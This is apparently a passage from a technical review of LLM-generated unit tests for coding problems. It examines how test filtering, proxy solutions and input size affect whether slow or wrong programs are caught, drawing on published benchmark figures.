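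Compared with simply asking for failing tests, this training raised Qwen2.5 7B's attack rate by only about two points, but it raised output accuracy by 17 points, back to the level the model had reached when it could write any valid test. The trained Qwen2.5 32B also produced slightly more useful tests than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Better training can therefore reduce the trade-off, although about 40% of the expected outputs from both trained Qwen models were still wrong.

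Prasad and colleagues also had the model answer each input eight times. They took the most common answer and discarded the test unless more than half the attempts agreed. Without this vote, the trained Qwen2.5 7B repaired 26.2% of a larger set of faulty programs, down from 37.5%. For tests written without seeing the faulty program, removing the vote lowered the repair rate by only 4 points. This difference fits the idea that the answers to error-revealing tests are less certain. The vote also builds a preference for answerable inputs into the system, whatever inputs the model itself tends to choose.

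These experiments concern wrong answers on short functions. An input that made a slow program run for an hour would not raise the attack rate if the program then printed the right output. UTGen shows that some models struggle to write tests that are both revealing and correctly labelled, but not that they would avoid large inputs for the same reason.

### From difficult answers to small inputs

A model that is bad at working out answers for large inputs could still write such inputs and attach wrong answers. The claim that it avoids them would be supported if its input sizes changed when the difficulty of answering changed.

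A record of the model's reasoning would also help. *Scoring Verifiers* prints one from a version of DeepSeek-R1 that is writing tests for a function comparing two short lists. The model goes through possible situations, including an empty list, zeros and negative numbers, and works out the expected result for some of them. At one point it reconsiders an answer. The model appears to choose a situation first and work out the answer afterwards, but a single example with lists of two or three numbers is little evidence about input size.

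Reasoning improves the tests. Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues had models write ten tests for each HumanEval exercise, then used the tests to rank several solutions, only one of which was fully correct. Tests by the reasoning model o3-mini ranked the correct solution first 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the best model without reasoning. The exercises are again short functions, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning models write larger inputs.

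Other evidence suggests that models have no general aversion to size. Luo and colleagues found that many test-generation methods ran out of memory or time trying to build inputs that were too large, such as huge graphs. Yet Cao and colleagues told models to use the maximum N to prevent tiny inputs, even though those models were writing generators, which don't need to contain any answers. A model that writes code to build inputs can therefore produce very large ones, but it can also produce small ones even when it has no answer to supply.

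### Other reasons for small inputs

The simplest alternative explanation for small inputs is that large ones take too much text. A cafeteria test at the full limits, with nine-digit prices and 100,000 refused pairs, takes about 3.2 million characters. Even the smallest test that would make the slow program run for a second needs about 20,000 prices, or 40,000 characters if every price has one digit. The model would also have to write exactly as many prices as it had stated. Li and Yuan limited each response to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, so their models could not have written a test this long even if they could work out the answer.

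In Python, `[7] * 100000` creates a list of 100,000 sevens, so an assert could contain a large input in a few characters. But the ACECODER prompt asks for constants, which discourages such expressions, and contest inputs are plain text, so every number has to be written out.

Models may also copy the size of the examples they see, along with the format. Li and Yuan removed the sample tests from their problems because models might copy them, but the demonstration in their prompt still used lists of at most five numbers. The demonstration in *Scoring Verifiers* used strings of at most nine characters. Contest samples are usually small too, because people have to be able to follow them.

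Some prompts explicitly instruct the model to write small inputs. The HARDTESTGEN prompt with the 300-character cap also instructs it to keep inputs about as long as the samples, and states that correct programs will supply the outputs. The inputs that missed the slow programs in the previous section were therefore small because of these instructions, not because larger ones would have been harder to answer.

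The purpose of the tests also affects the size of their inputs. Li and Yuan describe their prompt as asking for basic, edge and large-scale cases, but the prompt they print mentions only the first two. SymPrompt is designed to run every line of a program, which small inputs often do. An example from He and colleagues is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly replaces the pair with the smaller number and a remainder. A few small pairs run every line, but making the method take as many steps as possible requires neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, which the goal of covering every line doesn't call for.

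The existing comparisons can't separate these causes, because they change several things at once:

| | Model supplies the output | Trusted solution supplies the output |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the input out | ACECODER's method: N and M no larger than 5 in the cafeteria problem | HARDTESTGEN's direct method: at most 300 characters |
| Model writes code that produces the input | Not compared | HARDTESTGEN's generators: up to the problem's limits |

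Unlike the ACECODER tests, the generators don't require the model to supply an answer or write out the input. Either difference could explain why their tests are larger. It would help to have a case where the model writes code for the input but still has to state the answer, but this comparison doesn't include one.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A suitable experiment would start with a few hundred contest problems that have trusted solutions and known slow programs. The same model would write tests for each problem under prompts that differ in four ways, in every combination:

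| Possible cause of small inputs | Change to the prompt | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't supply the answers | Say that a trusted solution will produce the outputs | Inputs grow |
| Large inputs take too much text | Let the model write code that prints the input | Inputs grow |
| The model imitates the samples | Show samples with hundreds of items instead of five | Inputs grow towards the size of the samples |
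| The prompt suggests small tests | Ask for tests that catch slow programs | Inputs grow |

With two versions of each change, there would be 16 prompts. For every test, the researchers would record the input's size as a share of the permitted maximum, whether any stated answer was correct, and whether the slow programs timed out. They would have to record these results before filtering, since a filter that removed large tests would make it look as though the model had never written them.

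The most informative prompts would let the model write code to generate the input but require it to state the answer itself. If the length of the text is the main obstacle to large tests, the inputs should become large, even though some answers would be wrong. If working out the answer is the obstacle, the inputs should stay small or become large only in ways that keep the answer obvious, such as 100,000 dishes at the same price. Large inputs with obvious answers would be the clearest sign that the model chooses inputs it can answer.

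Turning reasoning on and off would also test whether accuracy limits input size. In the output-prediction benchmark, high reasoning raised gpt-5.6-sol's accuracy on the shorter runs from 46.2% to 93.0%. If accuracy is the limit, the model should write larger inputs with reasoning on when it has to supply the answers, and the difference should shrink or disappear when a trusted solution supplies them. If the difference stayed the same in both conditions, that would suggest better planning was the cause instead.

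## What filtering out wrong tests does to the suite

ACECODER's filter removed four of the 20 tests in the cafeteria suite. He et al. print only the 16 that remained, so the four removed tests may have been larger than the ones shown.

### ACECODER's filter

Zeng and colleagues started with 124,006 Python exercises from three public collections. Many of the tests that GPT-4o-mini wrote for them were wrong. The rewritten questions had no trusted solutions to check the tests against, so the researchers had a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one proxy solution for each question. They deleted every test that the proxy solution failed. If fewer than five tests were left, they deleted the question too, because it might be too ambiguous.

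| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 124,006 | 87,149 |
| Average tests per question | 18.26 | 15.87 |
| Tests in total (questions × average) | about 2.26 million | about 1.38 million |

Filtering removed 39% of all tests but lowered the average number of tests per question by only 13%, because the average after filtering leaves out the deleted questions.

Filtering removed 31% of the questions in Magicoder-OSS-Instruct, one of the three collections, but the average number of tests per question fell only from 17.21 to 16.33. For most questions in this collection, the program seems to have passed either nearly all of the tests or hardly any. It would pass hardly any if one of the two models had misread the question.

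### What agreement shows

The filter has no access to the right answer. It only checks whether GPT-4o-mini's expected output matches the output of Qwen's program, so there are four cases:

| | Program is right on this input | Program is wrong, crashes or runs too long |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output is right | The test stays | The filter deletes a good test |
| Expected output is wrong | The filter deletes a bad test | The filter deletes the test, unless both models made the same mistake |

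Two models can easily make the same mistake. In the river problem, both might subtract the lowest level from the highest without checking that the low one came first. For the levels 500, 100, 300 they would both answer 400 instead of 200. The filter would keep the test, and every correct program would fail it. If a problem has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, two wrong answers always match.

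Deleting good tests causes a different problem, because it can let slow programs pass. Suppose Qwen's program for the river problem tries every pair of days. It runs out of time on the flat river with 100,000 readings, so the filter deletes that test even though its expected output, 0, is right. The proxy solution always passes the filtered suite because the filter deletes every test the proxy fails. If the proxy is slow, the suite will therefore accept at least one slow program.

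Agreement doesn't show that an input is valid, either. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a problem in which a program must work out the lengths of the links in a chain from eight numbers. In one test, no whole-number lengths fit the numbers, but the validator did not check for this. The reference solution printed an answer anyway, which became the expected output, and the test rejected correct programs by another model, Qwen3-32B. A filter would have kept this test if its proxy had handled the impossible input the same way as the reference solution.

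### Sixteen small tests and four large ones

An invented example shows how this kind of filter could remove many of the large tests. Suppose a model writes 20 tests for a question, 16 small and 4 large. Its expected outputs are right for 95% of the small tests and 30% of the large ones, because large inputs usually take more work to answer. The proxy solution is right on 90% of the small inputs and 60% of the large ones. Assume for now that the errors are independent and that two wrong answers never match.

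| | Small | Large | Large tests as a share of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Expected output is right | 15.2 | 1.2 | 7.3% |
| Proxy is right as well | 13.68 | 0.72 | 5% |

Most of the drop comes from deleting tests that were wrong. A filter that deleted every wrong test and no others would already reduce the share of large tests to 7.3%. The rest of the drop comes from the proxy's errors, because it also deletes 40% of the correct large tests but only 10% of the correct small ones.

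For any set of accuracies, the ratio of large to small tests changes as follows:

ratio after = ratio before × (label accuracy × proxy accuracy on large tests) / (label accuracy × proxy accuracy on small tests)

In the example, 0.25 × (0.18 / 0.855) ≈ 0.053, or about one large test for every 19 small ones. If the two products are equal, the filter leaves the share of large tests unchanged. This can happen when the large inputs have obvious answers, like the flat river, and the proxy is fast. It also happens when a trusted solution supplies the outputs and a correct, fast program checks them.

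The example depends heavily on the 30% figure. In the output-prediction benchmark described earlier, gpt-5.6-sol with high reasoning was right on 93% of the shorter runs and 77% of the longer ones. With those label accuracies and a perfect proxy, the share of large tests would fall only from 20% to 17%. But the longer runs in that benchmark could be far shorter than a run on a full-size contest input.

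Whether tests survive independently matters less for the averages than for individual questions. A single large test can be enough to catch a slow program, so the important figure is the chance that at least one correct large test survives. If each of the four survives independently with probability 0.18, that chance is 1 − 0.82⁴, or 55%. But the same program runs on all four. Suppose it is right on all of them 60% of the time and on none of them otherwise, and that when it is right, each test survives independently with probability 0.3. The chance is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁴), or 46%, although the average number of survivors is 0.72 in both cases.

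The label and the proxy may also be wrong on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for both models. More correct tests would then survive, up to 1.2 large ones in this example. Wrong tests would also survive whenever both models gave the same wrong answer. With independent errors, both models are wrong on an average of 1.12 of the four large tests. If their answers matched in a quarter of those cases, 0.28 wrong large tests would survive alongside the 0.72 correct ones.

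### Questions that disappear

Zeng and colleagues deleted 36,857 questions, nearly 30% of the total. A program based on a misreading of an ambiguous question will fail most of the tests, but so will an incorrect program for a hard question. The five-test rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it may remove some of the hardest questions, along with any good tests they had. The researchers don't report how difficult the deleted questions were.

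To find difficult questions for reinforcement learning, they kept the quarter of the remaining questions with lower average pass rates and more variation between programs. This is risky because a low pass rate can also mean that a wrong test got through the filter.

Filters that rely on human solutions remove whole problems too. For their own dataset, He and colleagues ran up to eight human-written solutions per problem and required two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. This left no outputs for 5.85% of the 32,500 problems they attempted, or about 1,900. Chambon and colleagues filtered much more strictly, keeping 2,723 of 12,275 contest problems after rerunning human solutions, generating new tests and removing anything with doubtful labels. One of their rules removes problems with few correct solutions, which probably affects hard problems most. They say they accepted lower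 recall to get cleaner labels.

If filtering removes a question's large tests but leaves the question in the training data, slow programs can earn reward on it. Deleting the whole question avoids this, but it gives the model less practice on problems of that kind.

### The case for filtering

One wrong test is enough to make a suite reject correct programs. When He and colleagues tried ACECODER's method on 165 AtCoder problems, the filtered tests rejected 2.59% of correct programs. They did not test the unfiltered suites, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

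Zeng and colleagues measured the benefit differently, by using the tests to train a reward model, which scores programs without running them. It learned from pairs of programs, one of which had passed many more tests than the other. They trained one version using filtered tests and another using unfiltered tests. For every problem in several benchmarks, each version then picked the one it scored highest out of 16 attempts. The table gives the share of problems for which the chosen program passed the benchmark's own tests, for attempts written by two models.

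| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, unfiltered | Llama 3.1 8B, filtered | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, unfiltered | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8% | 77.4% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| HumanEval Plus (more tests) | 65.9% | 70.7% | 86.0% | 82.9% |
| MBPP Plus | 61.4% | 64.3% | 72.2% | 74.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.1% | 26.1% | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Average of all nine scores | 45.2% | 47.7% | 56.6% | 57.6% |

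Filtering raised the average by 2.5 points for Llama and 1.0 point for Qwen. Qwen's losses amount to two of 164 problems on HumanEval and five on HumanEval Plus, so chance could explain them. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gains to the consistency of the surviving tests, which all "point to the same implicit program". The tests would be consistent even if that program were wrong or slow.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of deleting tests from that of deleting questions. It also reflects little of the value of large tests. In the training pairs, the better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and lead the other by more than 40 percentage points. A slow program that failed one large test in a suite of 16 would still pass 94%, so it could be the better program in a pair.

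Filtering also helps agents that repair their own code. A wrong test can make such an agent break a correct program. Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy*, tested filtering with Reflexion, a system that writes a program, runs model-written tests on it and revises the program when they fail. On BigCodeBench, a collection of practical Python tasks, removing suspect tests raised the share of tasks solved from 56% to 67%.

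### Ranking programs without deleting tests

An older method uses agreement to choose between programs and leaves the tests alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had one model write many programs and many tests for the same problem. They ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. Each group's score is

score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

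and the method picks a program from the group with the highest score. In their example, two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, which beats a single program that passes four.

The method assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples from the model, and that two wrong programs rarely behave the same way by chance. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, it improved on a random choice among the model's programs in every collection:

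| Problems | Random choice correct | CodeT's choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% |
| APPS, interview | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| APPS, competition | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% |

On CodeContests, at least one of the model's 1,000 programs was correct for 13.9% of the problems, so CodeT missed most of the correct programs. The model is long out of date, but *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline.

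Slow programs violate the second assumption, because they all print the same correct outputs. Suppose 60 of 100 programs for the river problem are slow and 40 are fast. All of them pass 16 small tests, and only the fast ones pass the one large test. The slow group scores 60 × 16 = 960 and the fast group 40 × 17 = 680, so CodeT picks a slow program. The fast group would win only if the suite had at least nine large tests. CodeT can therefore pick a slow program even when filtering keeps the large test, if most of the programs are slow.

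### Filtering by the model's uncertainty

A filter can also judge tests without running a program. VALTEST, the system that Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues used with Reflexion, looks at how certain the model was when it wrote each test. At every token, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. VALTEST takes the five likeliest and computes their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅)

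The entropy H is close to zero when one candidate has nearly all the probability, and high when several are about equally likely. In one example, GPT-4o had to find the largest amount of water that fits between two lines in a list. It correctly answered 24 for one list, with an entropy of 0.1, and answered 8 instead of 20 for another, with an entropy of 1.3.

VALTEST computes the mean, maximum, minimum, sum and variance of the entropy, once for the input and once for the expected output. A classifier trained on tests of known validity turns these ten numbers into a score. VALTEST discards tests that score below 0.75 unless doing so would leave a function with fewer than three tests.

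Taherkhani and colleagues used the mutation score to check whether the remaining tests could still find faults. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and the score is the share of altered programs that the tests catch. Filtering raised the share of valid tests and lowered the mutation score in all 16 suites, which came from four models and four collections of problems.

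The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, where VALTEST kept 32% of the valid tests and the mutation score fell from 80% to 63%. For GPT-4o on the same problems, VALTEST kept 88% of the valid tests and the score fell by one point.

Removing wrong tests can't easily explain these losses. A test with a wrong expected output fails the original program and nearly all of its altered copies, so if the researchers had counted such tests, the initial scores would have been pushed towards 100%. Yet in one suite 61% of the tests were invalid and the initial score was only 63%. The researchers presumably counted only valid tests, in which case the scores fell because the filter removed good ones.

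How much a suite loses depends on how strict the filter is. These are the figures for GPT-3.5's tests on HumanEval, with at least five tests kept per function where possible:

| Minimum score | Tests kept | Valid tests | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2,688 | 74% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 2,237 | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| 0.65 | 1,958 | 84.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 1,553 | 89.2% | 79.0% |
| 0.85 | 1,179 | 89.7% | 77.8% |

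Raising the minimum from 0.75 to 0.85 removed 374 tests and increased validity by half a point. At that level, most of the tests the filter removes are valid.

Correcting suspect tests works better than deleting them. When GPT-4o reasoned through the suspect tests step by step and rewrote the wrong outputs, MBPP's mutation score rose from 82% to 86%, whereas deletion lowered it to 78%. Correction raised the share of valid tests from 70% to 78%, and deletion raised it to 83%.

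### Choosing a better proxy

ConVerTest, a later system from some of the same researchers, goes back to running programs but chooses its proxy more carefully. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, first have a model write test scenarios without expected outputs. The model then completes each scenario several times, and the most common version becomes the test. Separately, it writes several programs, asks itself questions about possible faults in each one, and revises them. ConVerTest groups the programs by the tests they pass, as CodeT does, but scores each group differently:

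score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

A program from the winning group becomes the proxy, and the system deletes every test it fails.

The deletion step raised the share of valid tests in all six suites and kept 89% to 96% of the valid ones. Mutation scores fell by two points in four suites and stayed the same in the other two. The table compares these results with VALTEST's, with each change measured from the suite just before filtering.

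| Filter | Change in share of valid tests | Change in mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| VALTEST, deleting suspect tests | +8 to +29 points | −1 to −17 points |
| VALTEST, correcting suspect tests (GPT-4o only) | +8 to +10 points | 0 to +4 points |
| ConVerTest | +7 to +39 points | 0 to −2 points |

The models and most of the problems differ, so the table doesn't prove that ConVerTest is the better filter. CodeT and ACECODER have no comparable figures because they measured the programs chosen with the tests, not the faults the tests could find.

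Taherkhani and colleagues found that weaker proxies made the filter delete more good tests. They weakened the proxies by removing the step in which the model questions and revises its programs. For the tests that Qwen3-Coder wrote on BigCodeBench, the filter then kept 85% of the valid tests instead of 91%, and the mutation score fell from 67% to 61%. The share of valid tests in the final suite stayed at 91%, so checking only that share would have missed the damage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) similarly warns that the share of correct tests measures how little effort was wasted, not how well the tests find bugs.

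ConVerTest can still choose a slow program as its proxy. With the 60 slow and 40 fast river programs, the slow group scores 16 × √60 ≈ 124 and the fast group 17 × √40 ≈ 108. A slow program therefore becomes the proxy, and ConVerTest deletes the one large test as invalid. Because the rule uses the square root of group size, four large tests would reverse the result, compared with nine under CodeT's rule.

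### Do filters remove more of the large tests?

He and colleagues say that longer tests "are likelier to contain hallucinations" and that ACECODER's filter removes them. Their evidence is the cafeteria suite. They give no removal rates by length, and neither do Zeng and colleagues or the VALTEST and ConVerTest papers. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, although doing so would take little more than counting the characters in each test before and after filtering.

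The VALTEST results hint indirectly that filtering may remove tests with long inputs more often. For Qwen2.5-Coder's tests on LeetCode problems, the average entropy of the input was almost the same in valid and invalid tests, yet a classifier that used only the five input features raised the share of valid tests from 66% to 82%. The classifier probably relied on something other than the average. It may have used the sum of the entropy, which tends to grow with the length of the input, and so rejected long inputs more often. But it might instead have used the maximum or the variance.

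Mutation scores are a poor measure of whether a suite catches programs that are correct but slow. A mutation, such as changing a sign or a number, usually changes a fast program's output and seldom makes the program slow while leaving it correct. A filter could therefore delete every large test in a suite without lowering the mutation score.

Large tests can survive filtering when the solutions used to check them are fast. Chambon and colleagues had a model write programs that generate large inputs, kept the tests on which human solutions agreed, and removed tests that caused too many time-outs. People had written those solutions for contests with time limits, so a correct test was much less likely to be removed because its input was large. On the final training problems, the slowest 1% of running times began at 3.71 seconds with the new large tests, compared with 0.463 seconds with the original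 ones. Part of this difference comes from a last step that kept only problems whose large tests separated fast programs from slower ones.

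## How many bad programs a small suite accepts

He and colleagues measured how many bad programs pass small tests, using 653 problems from AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces. GPT-4o and the two Qwen2.5-Coder models each wrote ten programs per problem. To get true verdicts, the researchers ran the AtCoder programs on official tests from a partial public archive and submitted a sample of the Codeforces programs to the site. They also collected ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems, with the site's verdicts.

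Official test suites also accept some bad programs. According to *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), the coding agent Codex audited 20,375 submissions that had passed official suites and found 589 bad ones, or 2.9%. Five agents together found at least 906. These errors are small compared with most of the differences below.

### The same labels with larger inputs

He and colleagues compared three versions of their own suites:

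- The direct version has up to ten inputs per problem, which GPT-4o wrote out itself in at most 300 characters each.
- The next version adds inputs from generator programs, which are random or, for problems with answers such as yes and no, cover each kind of answer.
- The full version, called HARDTESTS, also adds adversarial inputs, designed to break particular flawed programs.

Human-written trusted solutions supplied the expected outputs in all three versions, so those outputs are as reliable in the direct suites as in the full suites. Recall supports this, since the direct suites accepted between 92% and 98% of correct programs on average. If the direct suites are weak, the inputs must be the reason.

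The table gives average precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct and fast enough. The averages weight four difficulty levels equally.

| Programs written by | Direct inputs only | With random inputs | With adversarial inputs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.42% | 64.67% | 79.21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.07% | 73.18% | 81.54% |
| GPT-4o | 80.86% | 91.20% | 93.22% |
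| People | 62.69% | 76.82% | 79.08% |

Precision is highest for GPT-4o partly because more of its programs were good to begin with. For the smallest model, the figures mean the following for every 100 programs that a suite accepts:

| Suite | Good, all levels | Bad, all levels | Good, difficulty 4+ | Bad, difficulty 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inputs only | 42 | 58 | 8 | 92 |
| With random inputs | 65 | 35 | 48 | 52 |
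| With adversarial inputs too | 79 | 21 | 56 | 44 |

At difficulty 4 and above, precision rose from 7.97% with the direct suite to 55.88% once adversarial inputs were added. Counting per 100 accepted programs understates the improvement, because the better suites accept far fewer programs. All three versions accepted 95% of the correct programs at this level. If the direct suite accepts 8 correct programs and 92 bad ones, adding random inputs keeps the 8 correct programs but cuts the bad ones to about 9, and adding adversarial inputs cuts them to about 6.

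### How much the adversarial inputs add

For the smallest model, random inputs add an average of 22 points to precision and adversarial inputs add 15. But almost three-quarters of the gain from adversarial inputs comes from difficulty 2, where precision rose from 53% to 95%, almost entirely on Codeforces.

The Codeforces figures are less reliable because He and colleagues submitted half the programs on which HARDTESTS and two older test collections disagreed, but only 5% of the rest. A bad program that only HARDTESTS rejected was therefore ten times as likely to be in the sample as a good program that every suite accepted. He and colleagues don't mention correcting for this, and without a correction the weaker suites would look worse than they are.

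AtCoder doesn't have this problem, because the researchers could run every program on the official tests. They publish percentages instead of counts, but the smallest whole numbers that fit their AtCoder results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B are these:

| Difficulty | Direct inputs only | With random inputs | With adversarial inputs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 124 good, 42 bad | 124 good, 3 bad | 121 good, 3 bad |
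| 3 | 73 good, 100 bad | 72 good, 25 bad | 72 good, 11 bad |
| 4+ | 14 good, 129 bad | 14 good, 11 bad | 14 good, 10 bad |

On these problems, the random inputs caught most of the bad programs that the direct inputs had missed. Adversarial inputs helped noticeably only at difficulty 3. They raised average precision on AtCoder by 1 to 4 points, depending on the model, and by 2 points for human programs, whose verdicts were also complete. Random inputs added 11 to 26 points in the same comparisons. The smallest model wrote few correct programs for the hardest problems, so its precision there could change considerably with another sample.

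The larger suites differ from the direct ones in number of tests as well as input size, averaging 39 tests per problem compared with at most ten. To see how much the number of tests matters, He and colleagues randomly removed 60% of the tests from the full suites for 500 AtCoder problems, which would leave about 16 per problem. Precision fell by about 6 points. The full suites beat the direct ones on AtCoder by at least 12.8 points for every model, so the number of tests probably explains only part of the difference. Removing the same share of tests from the official suites lowered their precision by 0.63 points.

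### Slow programs among the accepted ones

Precision doesn't distinguish slow programs from wrong ones. A large random input can catch either, so the results above don't show how much of the improvement came from time-outs.

The comparison with SymPrompt, the method that aims to exercise every path through a program, gives a better idea. He and colleagues tested 163 programs by GPT-4o for 38 problems. Only one set of counts fits their percentages:

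| | Good programs accepted, out of 75 | Bad programs accepted, out of 88 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymPrompt | 71 | 43 | 62.28% | 94.67% |
| HARDTESTGEN | 68 | 3 | 95.77% | 90.67% |

SymPrompt's tests made none of the 36 slow programs time out. Unless some of those programs also printed wrong answers, SymPrompt accepted all 36, so slowness would account for most of its 43 mistakes in this small sample. HARDTESTGEN rejected every slow program.

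SymPrompt's tests ran 82% of the lines in the 163 programs, so a suite with fairly high coverage can still accept many bad programs. On the difficulty 4 problems in a separate set of 500 from AtCoder, SymPrompt's tests had a precision of 28.13%. HARDTESTGEN's tests had a precision of 84.18% when GPT-4o wrote them and 93.21% when the newer Claude 4 Sonnet did. In another AtCoder trial, ACECODER's model-labelled tests accepted about a third of the bad programs.

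### Where HARDTESTS does worse

Larger and more varied inputs don't always give the highest precision. On human-written programs, the tests in TACO, the older public collection, averaged 81.47% precision, compared with 79.08% for HARDTESTS. TACO was ahead at three of the four difficulty levels and behind at the hardest.

TACO also rejected more of the correct programs written by humans, about 19 of every 100 compared with 7 for HARDTESTS (recall of 80.77% and 93.03%). One cause is that TACO has no output checkers. He and colleagues describe a problem that asks for one number divided by another and allows an error of 0.001. A correct program printed its answers to ten decimal places and failed because TACO's tests compared the text of its output with a stored answer.

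Such a fault can raise a suite's overall precision. A suite that rejects every program for a problem removes the bad programs from the accepted pool as well as the good ones. If that problem had a higher share of bad programs than the others, the remaining pool has a higher precision. The published figures don't show how much of TACO's lead came from this.

HARDTESTS had the higher precision on model-written programs, and its lead shrank as the models got stronger, from 18 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 11 for the 14B model and 5 for GPT-4o. He et al. attribute this pattern to slow programs, which made up a larger share of the models' failures than of human programmers' failures.

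The stronger tests also cost some recall. He and colleagues write that the decrease is "always within 1%", but their own table shows larger losses:

| Programs | Recall, direct inputs only | Recall, full suite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, average | 97.22% | 95.35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, difficulty 4+ | 98.59% | 93.93% |
| GPT-4o, difficulty 4+ | 99.82% | 96.35% |
| People, difficulty 4+ | 91.72% | 89.35% |

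Time limits may cause some of these losses. For Fools and Roads, the problem about cities and routes, the large tests rejected three slow programs but also the only correct one. He et al. attribute this to a tight time limit and suggest using slightly smaller inputs or a machine more like the contest site's.

### An audit from 2022

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's researchers found the same weakness in tests that came mostly from people. They took 50 problems from each of several collections and, for each problem, examined by hand one model-written program that passed all the tests. They counted the programs with wrong outputs, then the programs that were either wrong or too slow. The difference is the share that were only too slow.

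| Tests | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or slow | Only slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% | 26% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% | 42% |

He and colleagues misread the last row. They write in their introduction that 46% of the programs accepted by CodeContests are correct but too slow, and they repeat the figure on their conference poster. The 46% includes the 4% that were wrong, so 42% were correct but too slow.

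The original CodeContests tests were short because they came from what Codeforces displays. The DeepMind team created more by making small changes to existing inputs, such as raising or lowering a number or swapping two characters. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. This made the expected outputs reliable, but the changes would seldom have made a short input much longer.

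The extra tests removed nearly all the programs that printed wrong answers, but far fewer of the slow ones. Among the 50 programs that passed the original tests, 19 had correct outputs, and 13 of those were slow. Among the 50 that passed the larger suites, 48 had correct outputs and 21 were slow. The slow share of all accepted programs rose because the added tests removed so many wrong programs, not because they favoured slow ones.

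With only 50 programs, a measured rate of 42% means the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. The programs came from a small model that had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, which gave it many chances to produce a bad program that passed. For HumanEval it had only 200 attempts. A stronger model that solves most problems on the first attempt would probably have fewer bad programs among those accepted.

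### Catching wrong answers

TC-Bench, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues, measures how well methods of writing tests catch wrong programs. It has 877 contest problems and 9,347 wrong programs. The researchers ran five methods with 13 models and calculated the hack rate, the share of wrong programs that fail at least one valid test. A test is valid if all eight correct programs chosen for its problem pass it.

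They wanted each wrong program to represent a different fault. Starting from the grid of programs and tests described earlier, they wrote 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, which turns every program into a row of numbers. For each problem they chose a set of rows in which no row can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. Linear algebra calls the largest possible size of such a set the rank of the grid. Many sets can have that size, so the researchers searched for one whose programs failed different tests as far as possible. For two programs, they measured the overlap as

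overlap = tests that both programs fail / tests that at least one of them fails

If one program fails tests 2 and 3 and another fails only test 3, the overlap is 1/2. Programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests were removed before the sets were chosen, because almost any suite would catch them.

The methods differ in how they produce inputs and expected outputs. The last three columns give the hack rate for three of the models.

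| Method | Inputs | Expected outputs | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUX | Written directly | Written directly | 29.23% | 16.99% | 23.69% |
| PSEUDO | Written directly | Majority vote of ten model-written programs | 26.67% | 11.68% | 36.03% |
| ALGO | Generator programs | One model-written brute-force solution | 24.49% | 29.22% | 30.83% |
| LCB | Generator programs | Correct program | 57.55% | 58.83% | 62.08% |
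| HARDTESTGEN | Mostly generator programs | Correct program | 50.55% | 49.42% | 62.96% |

Claude 4 with HARDTESTGEN had the best result, 62.96%. The two methods with access to a correct program did much better than the others. Generator programs alone weren't enough, since ALGO also uses them and scored close to the methods that write inputs directly. Only 24% to 32% of ALGO's tests were valid for these three models.

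In the comparison of HARDTESTGEN's own suites, all the expected outputs came from trusted solutions, and better inputs raised precision. In TC-Bench, ALGO and LCB both generate their inputs with programs, but only one has reliable expected outputs, and it caught about twice as many wrong programs. Their prompts also differ, so the outputs may not explain the whole gap. HARDTESTGEN adds a validator to an approach much like LCB's but did worse with most models. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its prompt, which has simpler examples and lets the model return no edge-case generator.

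TC-Bench doesn't measure whether a suite catches slow programs. The researchers kept only C++ submissions with the verdict "wrong answer", which excluded programs that had exceeded the official time limit. A method still gets credit if a chosen program times out on one of its tests, but this accounted for at most 2.45% of the wrong programs in the table's results. A method could be excellent at generating large inputs that catch slow programs and still gain almost nothing in its score.

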